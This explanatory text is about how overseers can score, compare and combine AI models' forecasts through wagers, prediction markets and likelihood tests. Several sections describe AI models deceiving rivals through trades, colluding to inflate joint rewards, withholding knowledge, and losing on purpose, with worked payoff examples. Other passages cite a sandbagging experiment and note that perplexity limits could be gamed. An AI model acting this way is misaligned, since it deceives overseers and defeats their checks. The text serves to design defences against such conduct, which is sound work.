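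$$w_i\,(s_i-\text{the others' score}-c\,w_i).$$

The last term penalizes large wagers increasingly heavily, so a model that expects to lead by *d* does best by wagering *d*/(2*c*). A model's own wager no longer affects the score it has to beat, and honesty stays optimal even if the rivals' wagers contain information. But the overseer may have to cover a loss on some questions. The limit on this loss doesn't depend on the number of models and falls as *c* rises.

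Luo and colleagues tested this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them trained for medicine. They left the models themselves unchanged. For each model, they trained a small network that chooses the wager based on the model's internal state. They then averaged the models' forecasts, weighted by wager. The table compares the accuracy of this average with that of three alternatives. The last alternative trains one network on the internal states of all the models, which an overseer of outside models would rarely have access to.

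| Questions | Equal weights | Weights by confidence | Learned wagers | Centrally trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research, four copies of one model, one given the relevant abstract | 71.7% | 79.2% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Medical exams, four different models | 76.5% | 74.4% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| General knowledge, four different models | 85.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Biomedical research, four different models, one given a relevant abstract and one an irrelevant one | 74.6% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% |

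On a synthetic forecasting task, the researchers gave evidence to only one of several copies of a model. The evidence often made that copy less certain, so weighting by confidence always ranked it last, while the learned wagers always ranked it first. This is probably the study's most useful result for an overseer, because a confident explanation might mislead someone who can't check it.

The wagers still depended on the models' own confidence estimates. On the medical exam questions, one model's stated confidence was wrong by 25 points on average. It wagered too much and lost coins, and correcting its calibration cut the loss by about half. Most of the questions came from exams and had known answers, so the study provides little evidence about how well models would wager on events that are months away.

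### Good forecasts with bad stakes

Betting also tests how well a model chooses its stakes, which plain scoring doesn't measure. Suppose A correctly gives each week a 70% chance of being busy, and someone always offers it even odds. Kelly betting stakes 40% of A's wealth each week, and that wealth then typically grows by 8.6% per bet. If A stakes 80% instead, its wealth shrinks by about 7% per bet in the long run, even though every bet is in its favour. If it stakes everything, the first quiet week bankrupts it, and it has a 17% chance of lasting five weeks.

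A developer could easily encourage reckless betting by accident. Staking everything multiplies A's *expected* wealth by 1.4 per bet, while Kelly betting multiplies it by only 1.16. Training that rewards the average final number of coins would therefore favour the reckless model, because a few enormous winnings outweigh many bankruptcies.

Language models have so far been poor at managing a bankroll over long periods. Grady and colleagues had leading models of early 2026 bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models received decades of match data, built their own forecasting programs and bet at real bookmakers' odds on 120 matchdays. Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. Only 3 of the 25 runs ended with a profit, and several went bankrupt. The researchers also consulted experts in quantitative betting to write a 52-point rubric for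 grading the strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 26.5% of the points. Giving that model the research literature on sports betting, or a different set of software tools, didn't help.

A model with good forecasts could still lose money to the bookmaker, because the odds included a margin of about 5.3%. For an outcome priced as an even chance, a bet was worth making only if the model's forecast was above 52.7%. But the rules required only one bet per matchday and allowed penny bets, so a model that recognized it had no edge could have kept nearly all its money. An overseer can therefore learn more from the bankruptcies about the models' staking than about their football knowledge.

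A shorter and easier experiment had more promising results. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In half of the runs, the predictors also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds, starting with a million coins. They were right in 81.5% of the 5,400 predictions with bets and 79.1% of the 5,400 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

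Predictions with larger stakes were more often right. Those with at most 1,000 coins behind them were right 74% of the time, rising to 76% for stakes up to 10,000, 89% for stakes up to 40,000 and 99% for the 170 predictions with larger stakes. Timing may explain part of this. The average bankroll had grown to 4.3 million coins by the last of the four rounds, so the predictors could afford the largest stakes when feedback had also made them more accurate. They bet against the house instead of each other, so the experiment had no market price. One model bet only a single coin on every question in a round, and in three runs the stakes added up to slightly more than the bankroll.

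Professional gamblers often protect themselves by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. In the example with even odds, staking half as much keeps about three quarters of the growth rate. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that fractional betting is the same as full Kelly betting on a forecast partway between one's own and the market price. It makes sense for a model that isn't sure its forecasts are better than the market's, but it weakens the link between wealth and likelihood. When the simulated traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed much more evenly spread and the price reacted mainly to recent outcomes. An overseer who wants the likelihood ratio should calculate it from the forecasts.

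### Poor traders and empty markets

A Kelly bettor that never says 0% or 100% can't go bankrupt, but a run of bad luck early on can leave a good model with too little wealth to affect the price. The same can happen with Hanson's market maker, which requires a deposit to cover the largest possible loss. When *b* is 100, moving the forecast from 60% to 70% takes a deposit of 28.8 coins. A model with only 10 coins left can move it no further than 63.8%, even if its own forecast of 70% is correct. The price would then not fully reflect the models' information, and the small trade would look to the overseer like low confidence. Plain scoring doesn't have this problem, because a model's past losses don't restrict its next forecast.

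Some models may bet so rarely that a market meant to find out what they know would reveal almost nothing. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) simulated a market in which each language model had \$10,000 and a personality with a certain tolerance for risk. In pilot runs, the models with a low tolerance put most or all of their money elsewhere and rarely bet, so the researchers removed them.

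Abstaining can also be sensible. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a sports forecasting site where the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. A model that has learned this from its losses should follow the price and stop betting, unless it has information that the others lack. An overseer watching the trades can't tell whether a model that isn't betting agrees with the price or has no opinion, but asking every model for a forecast would show which.

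### Learning from trades, and trading to mislead

The argument for using a market instead of a simple average is that traders can infer what others know from their bets. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. In each market, three models received private clues that together settled the answer to a yes/no question, and they traded through Hanson's market maker. Eight models took part across 1,772 markets at four levels of difficulty.

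At the two easier levels, the median market gave the correct answer a final probability of nearly 100%. This fell to 73% at the third level and 50% at the hardest, no better than chance. The hardest level resembled a puzzle in which people have to work out whether their own faces are dirty from the behaviour of others who can see them. It requires more than two steps of reasoning about what others know, which most human subjects in similar experiments can't manage either. Some markets at every level went badly wrong, but teams of more capable models had fewer of these failures.

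In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment in 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier ones at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they failed about as often, but their prices stayed near 50%, which an overseer would much prefer to the earlier models' often confidently wrong prices. Neither more rounds of trading nor letting the models send messages improved accuracy.

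Trading more than once also lets a model profit by deceiving the other. Suppose the market opens at 50%, *b* is 100, and A's forecast for a busy week is 80%. If A moves the price straight to 80%, its expected profit is 19 coins. Instead, A first moves the price down to 40%. B treats this as evidence that a busy week is less likely and moves the price to 20%. A then moves it up to 80%, which raises its total expected profit to 69 coins, 50 of them at B's expense. The overseer's payment and the final price are the same either way, but anyone who acted on the price in the meantime was misled. B's losses also make it look badly informed, although they came from relying on A's misleading trade.

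Chen and colleagues cite theoretical and empirical work showing that market traders may mislead each other for later profit. Galanis found that language models withheld information in their messages. In 99% of the markets, their public messages were on average shorter than their private notes. However, Galanis saw little sign of a plan. The models became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which would make sense if the market were about to close, but they did so even when it was due to run for nine rounds. They did not become more truthful at their own last chance to trade, and telling them to plan ahead made no difference. Models trained on trading profits might learn to mislead more effectively, since training would reinforce any bluff that worked. Letting each model trade only once per question removes the opportunity to mislead others for later profit.

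### When a market is worth running

If both models answer every question, the overseer gains little from making them bet, because a running total of their log scores gives the same wealth shares as a Kelly market. Scoring also avoids the risk that poor staking will distort a model's record.

A market is more useful when the models have different information and can combine it. In the earlier example, A reads flu reports, B reads the school calendar, and each alone can forecast only 70% or 30%. With Hanson's market maker, if A moves the price to 70%, B can infer that the flu reports suggest a busy week. B then moves the price to 90% if the calendar also suggests one, or to 50% if it doesn't. The overseer gets the better forecasts without having to fit a regression to past results. B needs only one step of reasoning about A, which language models seem to manage well. The profits would be misleading,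 though. With *b* at 100, A earns 8.2 coins per question on average and B earns 10.2, although they are equally well informed. If B traded first, the figures would be reversed.

Betting also suits an overseer who can't make the models answer, for example because outside developers run them. Letting each model pick its questions distorts a plain contest, but in a market those choices are informative, and wagers like those in Luo and colleagues' study can show how large an advantage a model predicts for itself. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes a market where traders bet on which AI model is better at a task and submit test questions as evidence. If nothing else can resolve the bet, the market draws the winner at random, with better odds for models that answer more of the submitted questions correctly. The paper gives proofs and a design but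 no experiments.

An overseer who wants to judge the models and also get the best combined forecast can collect sealed forecasts before opening the market. The likelihood ratio is then calculated from the sealed forecasts, and the final market price serves as the combined forecast. The sealed forecasts should stay hidden until the question resolves, so that no model can use them to mislead its rival.

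## Shared errors and collusion between the models

Every method so far works only if the models sometimes disagree. If A and B submit the same forecast every week, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the contest runs, whether both forecasters are excellent or useless.

Suppose flu warnings reach the hospital network in half of all weeks, and the chance of a busy week is 90% after a warning and 50% otherwise. Two models that use the warnings correctly both forecast those probabilities. Two models that ignore the warnings both forecast 70% every week. Two models that have learned the link backwards both forecast 50% after a warning and 90% otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 1 in all three cases. A cross-calibration check would catch the backwards pair, because only half of the weeks they forecast at 90% would be busy. It would pass the pair that ignores the warnings, because 70% of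 weeks are busy.

Models may agree without colluding, because they are trained on much of the same text. But they may also get a higher reward for agreeing than for reporting their actual estimates, depending on how the overseer rewards them.

### What two uninformed models can get away with

Feinberg and Stewart pointed out that a likelihood comparison can't stop forecasters when all of them are ignorant and strategic. Even a scheme as simple as two models both answering 50% every week works, because the likelihood ratio between them will never reach a cutoff of 20 in either direction.

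Sandroni and Olszewski (2009), in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*, showed that the problem extends well beyond likelihood, to comparisons that must pass any forecaster who knows the truth. According to a summary in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019), two uninformed forecasters can independently pass such a test, even when the overseer has unlimited data.

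For a test with a deadline, the earlier minimax argument shows why, provided the test passes an informed model whatever its rival does:

1. Hold B's strategy fixed. B knows nothing, so its forecasts depend only on the record so far and on chance, and A can treat them as part of the test. A then faces a test of a single forecaster, so it has a strategy that passes at least 95% of the time on every sequence of outcomes.
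2. Holding A's strategy fixed instead gives B such a strategy in the same way.
3. A fixed-point theorem, of the kind John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees that some pair of strategies does this for both models at once.

The first step fails if B is informed, which is why Al-Najjar and Weinstein had to assume that one of the forecasters is informed. The argument also proves only that a suitable pair of strategies exists. Two ignorant models from unrelated developers might never find such a pair for a complicated test, though "always say 50%" is easy to find for a likelihood comparison.

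The strict version of cross-calibration escapes the result because it fails some informed forecasters, but it depends on the models randomizing independently. In week 41, the uninformed hospital model that stays calibrated answered 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. Two such models drawing separately would give different answers four times out of nine, and the weeks with one answer of 40% and one of 50% can't be busy both 40% and 50% of the time. If both models used the same draw, they would always give the same answer, and checking each against the other would add nothing to an ordinary calibration test, which an uninformed model can pass.

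Feinberg and Stewart left open whether an overseer could give correlated forecasters a reason not to cooperate. Barreras and Riascos's contract shows how hard this is. Each forecaster receives its advantage over the rival in Brier score, plus a small bonus. An informed forecaster always expects to earn at least the bonus, so it accepts. An uninformed one that judges the contract by its worst case has to consider that its rival might be informed. Suppose it thinks the chance of a busy week could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Its safest forecast is 50%, which could be off by 30 points and cost it 0.09, so it declines if the bonus is only 0.05. (The paper's formula would set the bonus at 0.18, which is too generous, since a model could then answer 50% and come out ahead even in the worst case.)

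The contract relies on each forecaster being unsure about the other. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that two uninformed forecasters who submit identical forecasts are certain to make money. If both models forecast 50% every week, each collects the weekly bonus of 0.05, even with no information about hospitals.

### Mistakes the models learned in common

People who read the same sources or had the same education also tend to make the same mistakes. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (2021) cites this dependence as one of the biggest difficulties in combining several people's judgements into one forecast.

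*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among copies of one language model. Ten agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, traded through Hanson's market maker on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In some markets, some of the agents were instructed to bet against the truth. The average correlation between the errors of two honest agents was 0.70.

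If *N* forecasters have errors with a pairwise correlation of ρ, a formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent forecasters who would be equally informative:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Ten agents are equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more agents hardly helps, because this effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents. Begin and colleagues tested markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and the markets were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70%. The paper's claim that 1,000 such agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters is extrapolated from the formula for the effective number. The extrapolation seems safe as long as the correlation doesn't fall in larger markets.

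The agents could see the market price, but this explains little of the correlation between them. When the researchers ran models separately with no market, two runs of the same model still had a correlation of 0.68, averaged over four model families, and two models from different families had a correlation of 0.40.

Much of the similarity seems to come from preference training, in which a developer shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Begin and colleagues compared published versions of the same models from before and after a common form of it, called direct preference optimization:

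| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Tulu results are more convincing. The Princeton model was close to guessing before preference training, and guesses don't correlate, so part of its jump in correlation may only show that it had stopped guessing. The paper's explanation is that preference training concentrates a model's answers on the type that scored well, so repeated runs produce the same one.

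A high correlation between copies isn't necessarily a defect, however, because it partly measures how consistently a model answers. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question would have a correlation of 1 with its own copies, however accurate it was. Preference training also made the larger Tulu model right about ten percentage points more often. Conversely, Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation among copies of Llama 3.1 to 0.21 by making its answers much more random, but its accuracy dropped from 69.5% to 61.9%. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so by its measure ten of these noisier copies are worth 3.4 independent forecasters instead of 1.5.

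These figures need further care when applied to forecasts, because TruthfulQA asks about facts. Two models that both get a fact wrong have both made a mistake. But if two informed models both give a busy week a 70% chance, both will be on the wrong side in every quiet week. Their errors will have a correlation of 1, although neither could have done better. High error correlation on forecasting questions can therefore come from shared knowledge as easily as from shared ignorance, and a likelihood ratio of 1 is ambiguous in the same way.

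*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduces a similarity measure for questions with known answers that corrects for how often accurate models agree by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, that is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to an answer, so 49% and 51% don't count as complete disagreement, and 51% and 99% don't count as complete agreement.

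By this measure, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models become more alike as the models become more capable. Begin and colleagues cite a separate 2025 survey of more than 350 language models that found the same pattern. Both studies predate the models of 2026, so the trend may have changed. If it hasn't, an overseer who picks the two strongest available models to check each other will probably pick two that make similar mistakes.

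An overseer whose ratio stays near 1 might ask a third model to read both explanations and choose one. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this judge would often favor the model more like itself. They had nine judge models grade the free-text answers of many other models on 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Candidates that resembled the judge more got higher grades, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Because accurate candidates naturally resemble a competent judge, the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the link remained for every judge. The overseer is better off waiting for more real outcomes, which don't have this bias.

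### Raising the total score together

Models with different beliefs may also report the same forecast because it pays. Suppose the overseer rewards each model with its own log score, and A believes the chance of a busy week is 90% while B believes it is 50%. If both report 70%, their combined reward is higher whatever happens:

| A and B report | Combined log score if busy | Combined log score if quiet |
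|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% (honest) | −0.80 | −3.00 |
| 70% and 70% | −0.71 | −2.41 |
| 75% and 75% | −0.58 | −2.77 |

Economists call a guaranteed gain like this arbitrage. The logarithm rises more slowly at higher probabilities, so two middling probabilities score higher in total than a high one and a low one with the same average. At 75%, the pair gains 0.22 nats in either case. The overseer gives out more reward and loses the disagreement that would have shown which model was better informed.

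The gain is largest on exactly the questions that would have been most informative. For honest forecasts *p* and *q*, the most that the pair can be sure of gaining is

$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right).$$

The expression inside the logarithm also appeared earlier, in the limit on how long an informed model needs to pull ahead of its rival. If one model believes the probability is 55% and the other believes it is 50%, colluding earns them only 0.0025 nats, but that question would hardly have separated them anyway.

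Neither model gains by changing only its own forecast. By their own estimates, A loses 0.07 nats by reporting 75% instead of 90%, and B loses 0.14 nats by reporting 75% instead of 50%. Each makes the change because it expects to gain more from the other's change. Collusion therefore benefits the models only if they share their reward or can rely on each other to reciprocate. A developer could create shared rewards by accident, such as by training two copies of one model on their combined score.

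Simon French raised this problem with proper scores in 1985. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2011), SangIn Chun and Ross Shachter showed that it also affects competitive scores, such as Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, which gives each forecaster its own score minus the average of the others' scores.

With only two models, the rewards add up to zero whatever the models report, so the pair has nothing to gain from the overseer. With three models, two can gain at the expense of the third. If A and B collude against C, their combined reward is

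$$\frac{S_A+S_B}{2}-S_C,$$

where each *S* is a model's log score. By both reporting 75% in the example, A and B gain 0.11 nats whether the week is busy or quiet, and C loses the same amount although it has done nothing wrong. An overseer who adds a third competitor for safety can therefore make collusion profitable.

In *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020), Rupert Freeman, David Pennock and colleagues looked for ways to prevent such gains. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden settled the question in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2022) by finding rewards that make honesty strictly optimal for each forecaster and leave no group with a guaranteed gain. In their scheme, a group's combined reward depends only on the average of its forecasts, and any change in that average lowers the reward under at least one outcome.

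Under a simple rule for three models, each model loses its Brier score and receives an extra amount that depends only on the other two models' forecasts, so it can't raise that amount by misreporting. If those two forecasts add up to *s*, the extra amount is *s*² after a busy week and *s*² − 4*s* after a quiet one. Suppose C forecasts a 60% chance of a busy week. If A and B report 90% and 50%, they receive a total of 3.20 after a busy week and −8.00 after a quiet one. They receive the same totals if they both report 70%. If they both report 75%, their total rises to 3.52 after a busy week but falls to −8.28 after a quiet one, so the gain is no longer guaranteed.

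This rule would be awkward to use for training. The extra amount varies between −4 and +4, while a model's own Brier score varies only between 0 and 1, so the other models' forecasts would determine most of the reward. The rule also doesn't penalize A and B for both saying 70%, but only removes the gain from it. If they had some other reason to hide their disagreement, they could still do so without losing any reward.

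Language models can settle on mutually profitable behaviour without anyone telling them to. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer showed this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), where pairs of GPT-4 agents repeatedly set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market. Each agent had instructions to maximize its own firm's long-run profit, with no suggestion to cooperate. Prices rose well above the competitive level. They were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units.

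Two firms that both raise their prices gain at their customers' expense, much as two models rewarded separately by log score can both gain at the overseer's expense. The pricing experiment is therefore a reason to expect collusion under separate rewards. It is much weaker evidence about a zero-sum pair, because the two models cannot both gain.

### Losing on purpose and saying nothing

A zero-sum reward removes the gain from colluding only within the contest. The overseer usually also acts on the result, for example by deploying the winner or restricting a model found to know too much about a sensitive subject, and the models' gains and losses from those actions need not add up to zero. An informed model that prefers the consequences of losing may lose deliberately.

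A model can deliberately lose quickly. Suppose the true chance of a busy week is always 70%, A's estimate is correct, and B reports 50%. If A reports its estimate honestly, it takes about 36 weeks on average to lead by 20 to 1. If A reports 30% instead, B leads by 20 to 1 after about 12 weeks. Over those 12 weeks, A loses roughly 4 nats of reward compared with honest reporting, so it would do this if B's victory was worth more than that to A. The 5% limit on wrong verdicts doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the informed model reports its actual estimate.

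Language models have deliberately underperformed in experiments. For *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the evaluation group Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with documents saying that a high score would lead to that skill being removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of the questions right, compared with 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well. The models are old and the situation was artificial, but it resembles a forecasting contest in which winning has a downside for the model.

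An overseer can fairly easily catch a model that loses by being systematically wrong. If weeks turn out to be busy 70% of the time when model A forecasts a 30% chance, an ordinary calibration check would soon show that reversing A's forecasts makes them useful. It is much harder to catch a model that forecasts 50% every week, because its record is identical to that of a model with no useful information. Although a long winning record is hard to fake, a poor record may mean only that the model deliberately left information out of its forecasts.

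Two models can also withhold information together, and zero-sum scoring doesn't penalize them for it. Suppose both correctly estimate that an event has a 70% chance. Their scores cancel out whether both report 70% or both report 50%, so each nets zero either way. If they were scored separately, reporting 50% would lower each model's expected score by 0.08 nats a week.

The overseer could compromise by rewarding each model with its own score minus, say, 90% of its rival's. Honesty would still be the best choice for a model acting alone. The pair would gain 0.022 nats instead of 0.22 from the collusion in the earlier example, and joint silence would reduce its reward by 0.016 nats a week instead of 0.16. But the two figures always shrink together, so the overseer can't reduce the gain from collusion without also reducing the penalty for silence. If the models might share an interest in hiding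 what they can do, silence is probably the greater danger, which argues for keeping part of each model's reward independent of its rival's score.

### Checking both models against a baseline

The simplest protection against a pair that agrees is a third forecaster that the overseer runs itself. It can be as crude as the share of past weeks that were busy. In the example with flu warnings, this baseline soon settles near 70%, and it separates pairs that the likelihood ratio between A and B can't:

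| What both models do | Average weekly gain on the baseline (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the warnings correctly | +0.10 | Both lead the baseline by 20 to 1 after about 29 weeks |
| Ignore them and say 70% | 0 | No verdict |
| Read them backwards | −0.34 | The baseline leads both by 20 to 1 after about 9 weeks |

If either model were informed and honest, the baseline would have at most a 5% chance of ever leading that model by 20 to 1. If the baseline has led both models by that margin, an overseer can safely stop relying on them, whichever model is ahead of the other.

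Comparison with the baseline doesn't show whether the pair in the second row lacks information or is withholding it. Two models that knew the 90% and 50% probabilities but agreed to report 70% would produce the same record. In either case their forecasts add nothing to the hospital's own average, so the overseer knows not to pay for them. A pair that withheld only part of its knowledge would still beat the baseline, and the overseer would have no sign that anything was missing. A better baseline would reveal more of the missing information. For example, one that used the flu warnings would beat the pair reporting 70% by 0.10 nats a week, which would show that useful information was available and that neither model had reported it.

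The baseline works better as a check than as the basis for the reward. If the overseer rewarded each model with its own score minus the baseline's, neither model could affect the score it had to beat. The models would in effect receive separate log scores again, and colluding would again guarantee 0.22 nats.

### Keeping the models apart

Sealed forecasts stop one model from copying or correcting another within the same week, but they don't prevent mistakes that both models learned in training. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between copies of a model was about the same whether the agents traded in a shared market or answered alone.

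Sealing the forecasts may also fail to keep them secret. With zero-sum scoring, a model can work out its rival's exact forecast from its own forecast, the outcome and its reward. To return favours or punish a model that stops cooperating, each model needs information about what the other did. An overseer worried about this should withhold the rewards as well as the forecasts until the contest ends.

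Using models from different developers makes a shared reward less likely and partly reduces the overlap in errors. By Begin and colleagues' formula, two copies of the same model are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 for two models from different families. At a correlation of 0.40, the total stays below 2.5 no matter how many families the overseer adds.

Begin and colleagues also tried giving ten copies of Llama 3.1 different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. This lowered the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as with different model families, without a clear change in accuracy. Assigning roles is easy and may be worth doing for a combined forecast, but it seems a weak defence against collusion, because the same developer trained every copy on the same data and for the same rewards.

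Giving the models different sources is probably more useful than giving them different roles. A model that reads flu reports and a model that reads the school calendar will disagree for reasons relevant to the outcome, whereas a sceptic and an optimist with the same information may differ only in tone. Differences in knowledge also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, across 12 pairs, and found that the strong model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike.

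### Rewarding a model for breaking ranks

A zero-sum reward already gives each model an incentive to break an agreement. Suppose A assigns an event a probability of 90%, B assigns it 50%, and they have agreed to report 70%. Judged by its own probability, A's expected gain from reporting 90% while B keeps to the agreement is 0.12 nats, taken from B's score, and B's expected gain from reporting 50% while A keeps to it is 0.09 nats.

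An explicit bonus for disagreeing would reward disagreement that has no basis. Suppose both models believe 70% and B reports it. If A receives its log score plus 0.005 nats for every percentage point of difference between the two forecasts, A's best report is about 58%. Any such bonus, however small, gives A a reason to move away from a shared honest forecast, because a slight deviation lowers its expected log score by less than the bonus adds.

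Zero-sum scoring gives models an incentive to break an agreement, but that incentive is weaker when the same models meet every week, because a model that gains 0.12 nats today may lose its partner's cooperation for the rest of the year. The overseer can limit this effect by changing the pairings often and without notice, and by bringing in newly trained models that have no history with the others. A new model that reports honestly will outscore a rival that withholds what it knows, and its lead will grow fastest on the questions where the rival withholds the most.

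## What a winning record says about questions that never resolve

Suppose A has beaten B at predicting weekly admissions by far more than 20 to 1. The hospital network's board must decide whether to build a second site, and asks both models how likely the network is to need one by 2045. A puts the probability at 30% and B at 60%. Nobody will know the answer for almost twenty years, and if the board builds the site, nobody may ever learn whether the network could have managed without it. The board would like to trust A here too because A has predicted better so far.

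The likelihood comparison's guarantees cover only the questions the overseer scored, so they don't justify extending the verdict to a question that never resolves. To extend it, the board has to assume that the new question is similar to the scored ones, that the models put the same effort into it, and that neither model has a reason to answer differently when nobody will score the answer.

### When the record carries over

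A may have won because it uses flu reports, which help predict next week's admissions but hardly help predict admissions in 2045. Those depend more on birth rates and on what other hospitals build, and B could be better at predicting both. A's record would still be useful evidence that it handles probabilities sensibly, but the board would also be relying on A's predictions about births and hospital construction, which the contest never tested.

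Even when questions look alike, the record can mislead because some answers arrive sooner than others. Suppose the overseer asks 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by 2045?", each with a true chance of 30%. A correctly answers 30% to all of them and B answers 90%. Any question that resolves in the first few years resolves "yes", because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2045. Three early resolutions therefore put B ahead by 27 to 1. The 5% limit on wrong verdicts doesn't apply, because the outcomes determined which questions the overseer counted. To avoid this, the overseer can use questions with near deadlines and count each one only at its deadline, even if the event happens earlier.

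Effort is easier to control. All eight models that Metaculus ran with extra reasoning scored higher with it, so a record that A built with an hour of searching is poor evidence about an answer it gives in ten seconds. The overseer can fix the time and the tools, but not how the model uses them. A model trained on resolved questions has learned to search where searching raised its score, and it may stop searching early on a subject where it never did.

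The last assumption is the most fragile. Suppose A's actual estimate of the chance of needing a second site is 30%, but the board obviously wants to build and gives higher ratings to answers it likes. If the question were scored, reporting 60% would lower A's score by 0.18 nats on average. If it is unscored, there is no such penalty, so even a slight reward for pleasing the board is enough to change the answer. The problem is worse for questions in which the model may have a stake, such as whether the network should still be paying for A in ten years.

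Even on scored questions, the record shows only the knowledge a model used in its forecasts, which may be less than it has. B may have lost deliberately, so the board can't conclude that B lacks useful information about 2045.

### Likelihood as a general yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using likelihood for a much broader inference, from how well a model predicts text to how capable it is in general. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and this prediction is then compared with the actual next token in the document. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is its average log score per token with the sign flipped, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model did as well as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. Each prediction resolves immediately,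 so the supply of resolved questions is almost unlimited.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. These would include common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first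 limit should be or who would check it.

OpenAI published log-perplexities for 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the last model would typically assign a passage of about 20 tokens 20 times the probability that GPT-4 does. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the decline in loss at 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year since then.

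Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan uses, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

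| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

In a head-to-head contest at predicting OpenAI's code, GPT-4.5 would lead the model underlying o3 by 20 to 1 after roughly 110 tokens. Yet o3 is more capable by 12 points, and a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Similarly, a forecasting record gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

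The second drawback is that the measure is easy to game. According to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A proper score rewards honesty only in a forecaster who wants a high score, and a developer under a limit wants a low one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in 500 contains a Z and the model's log score on each of those drops by 50, its average loss rises by 0.1, which would take the 0.76 model two thirds of the way back to GPT-4.

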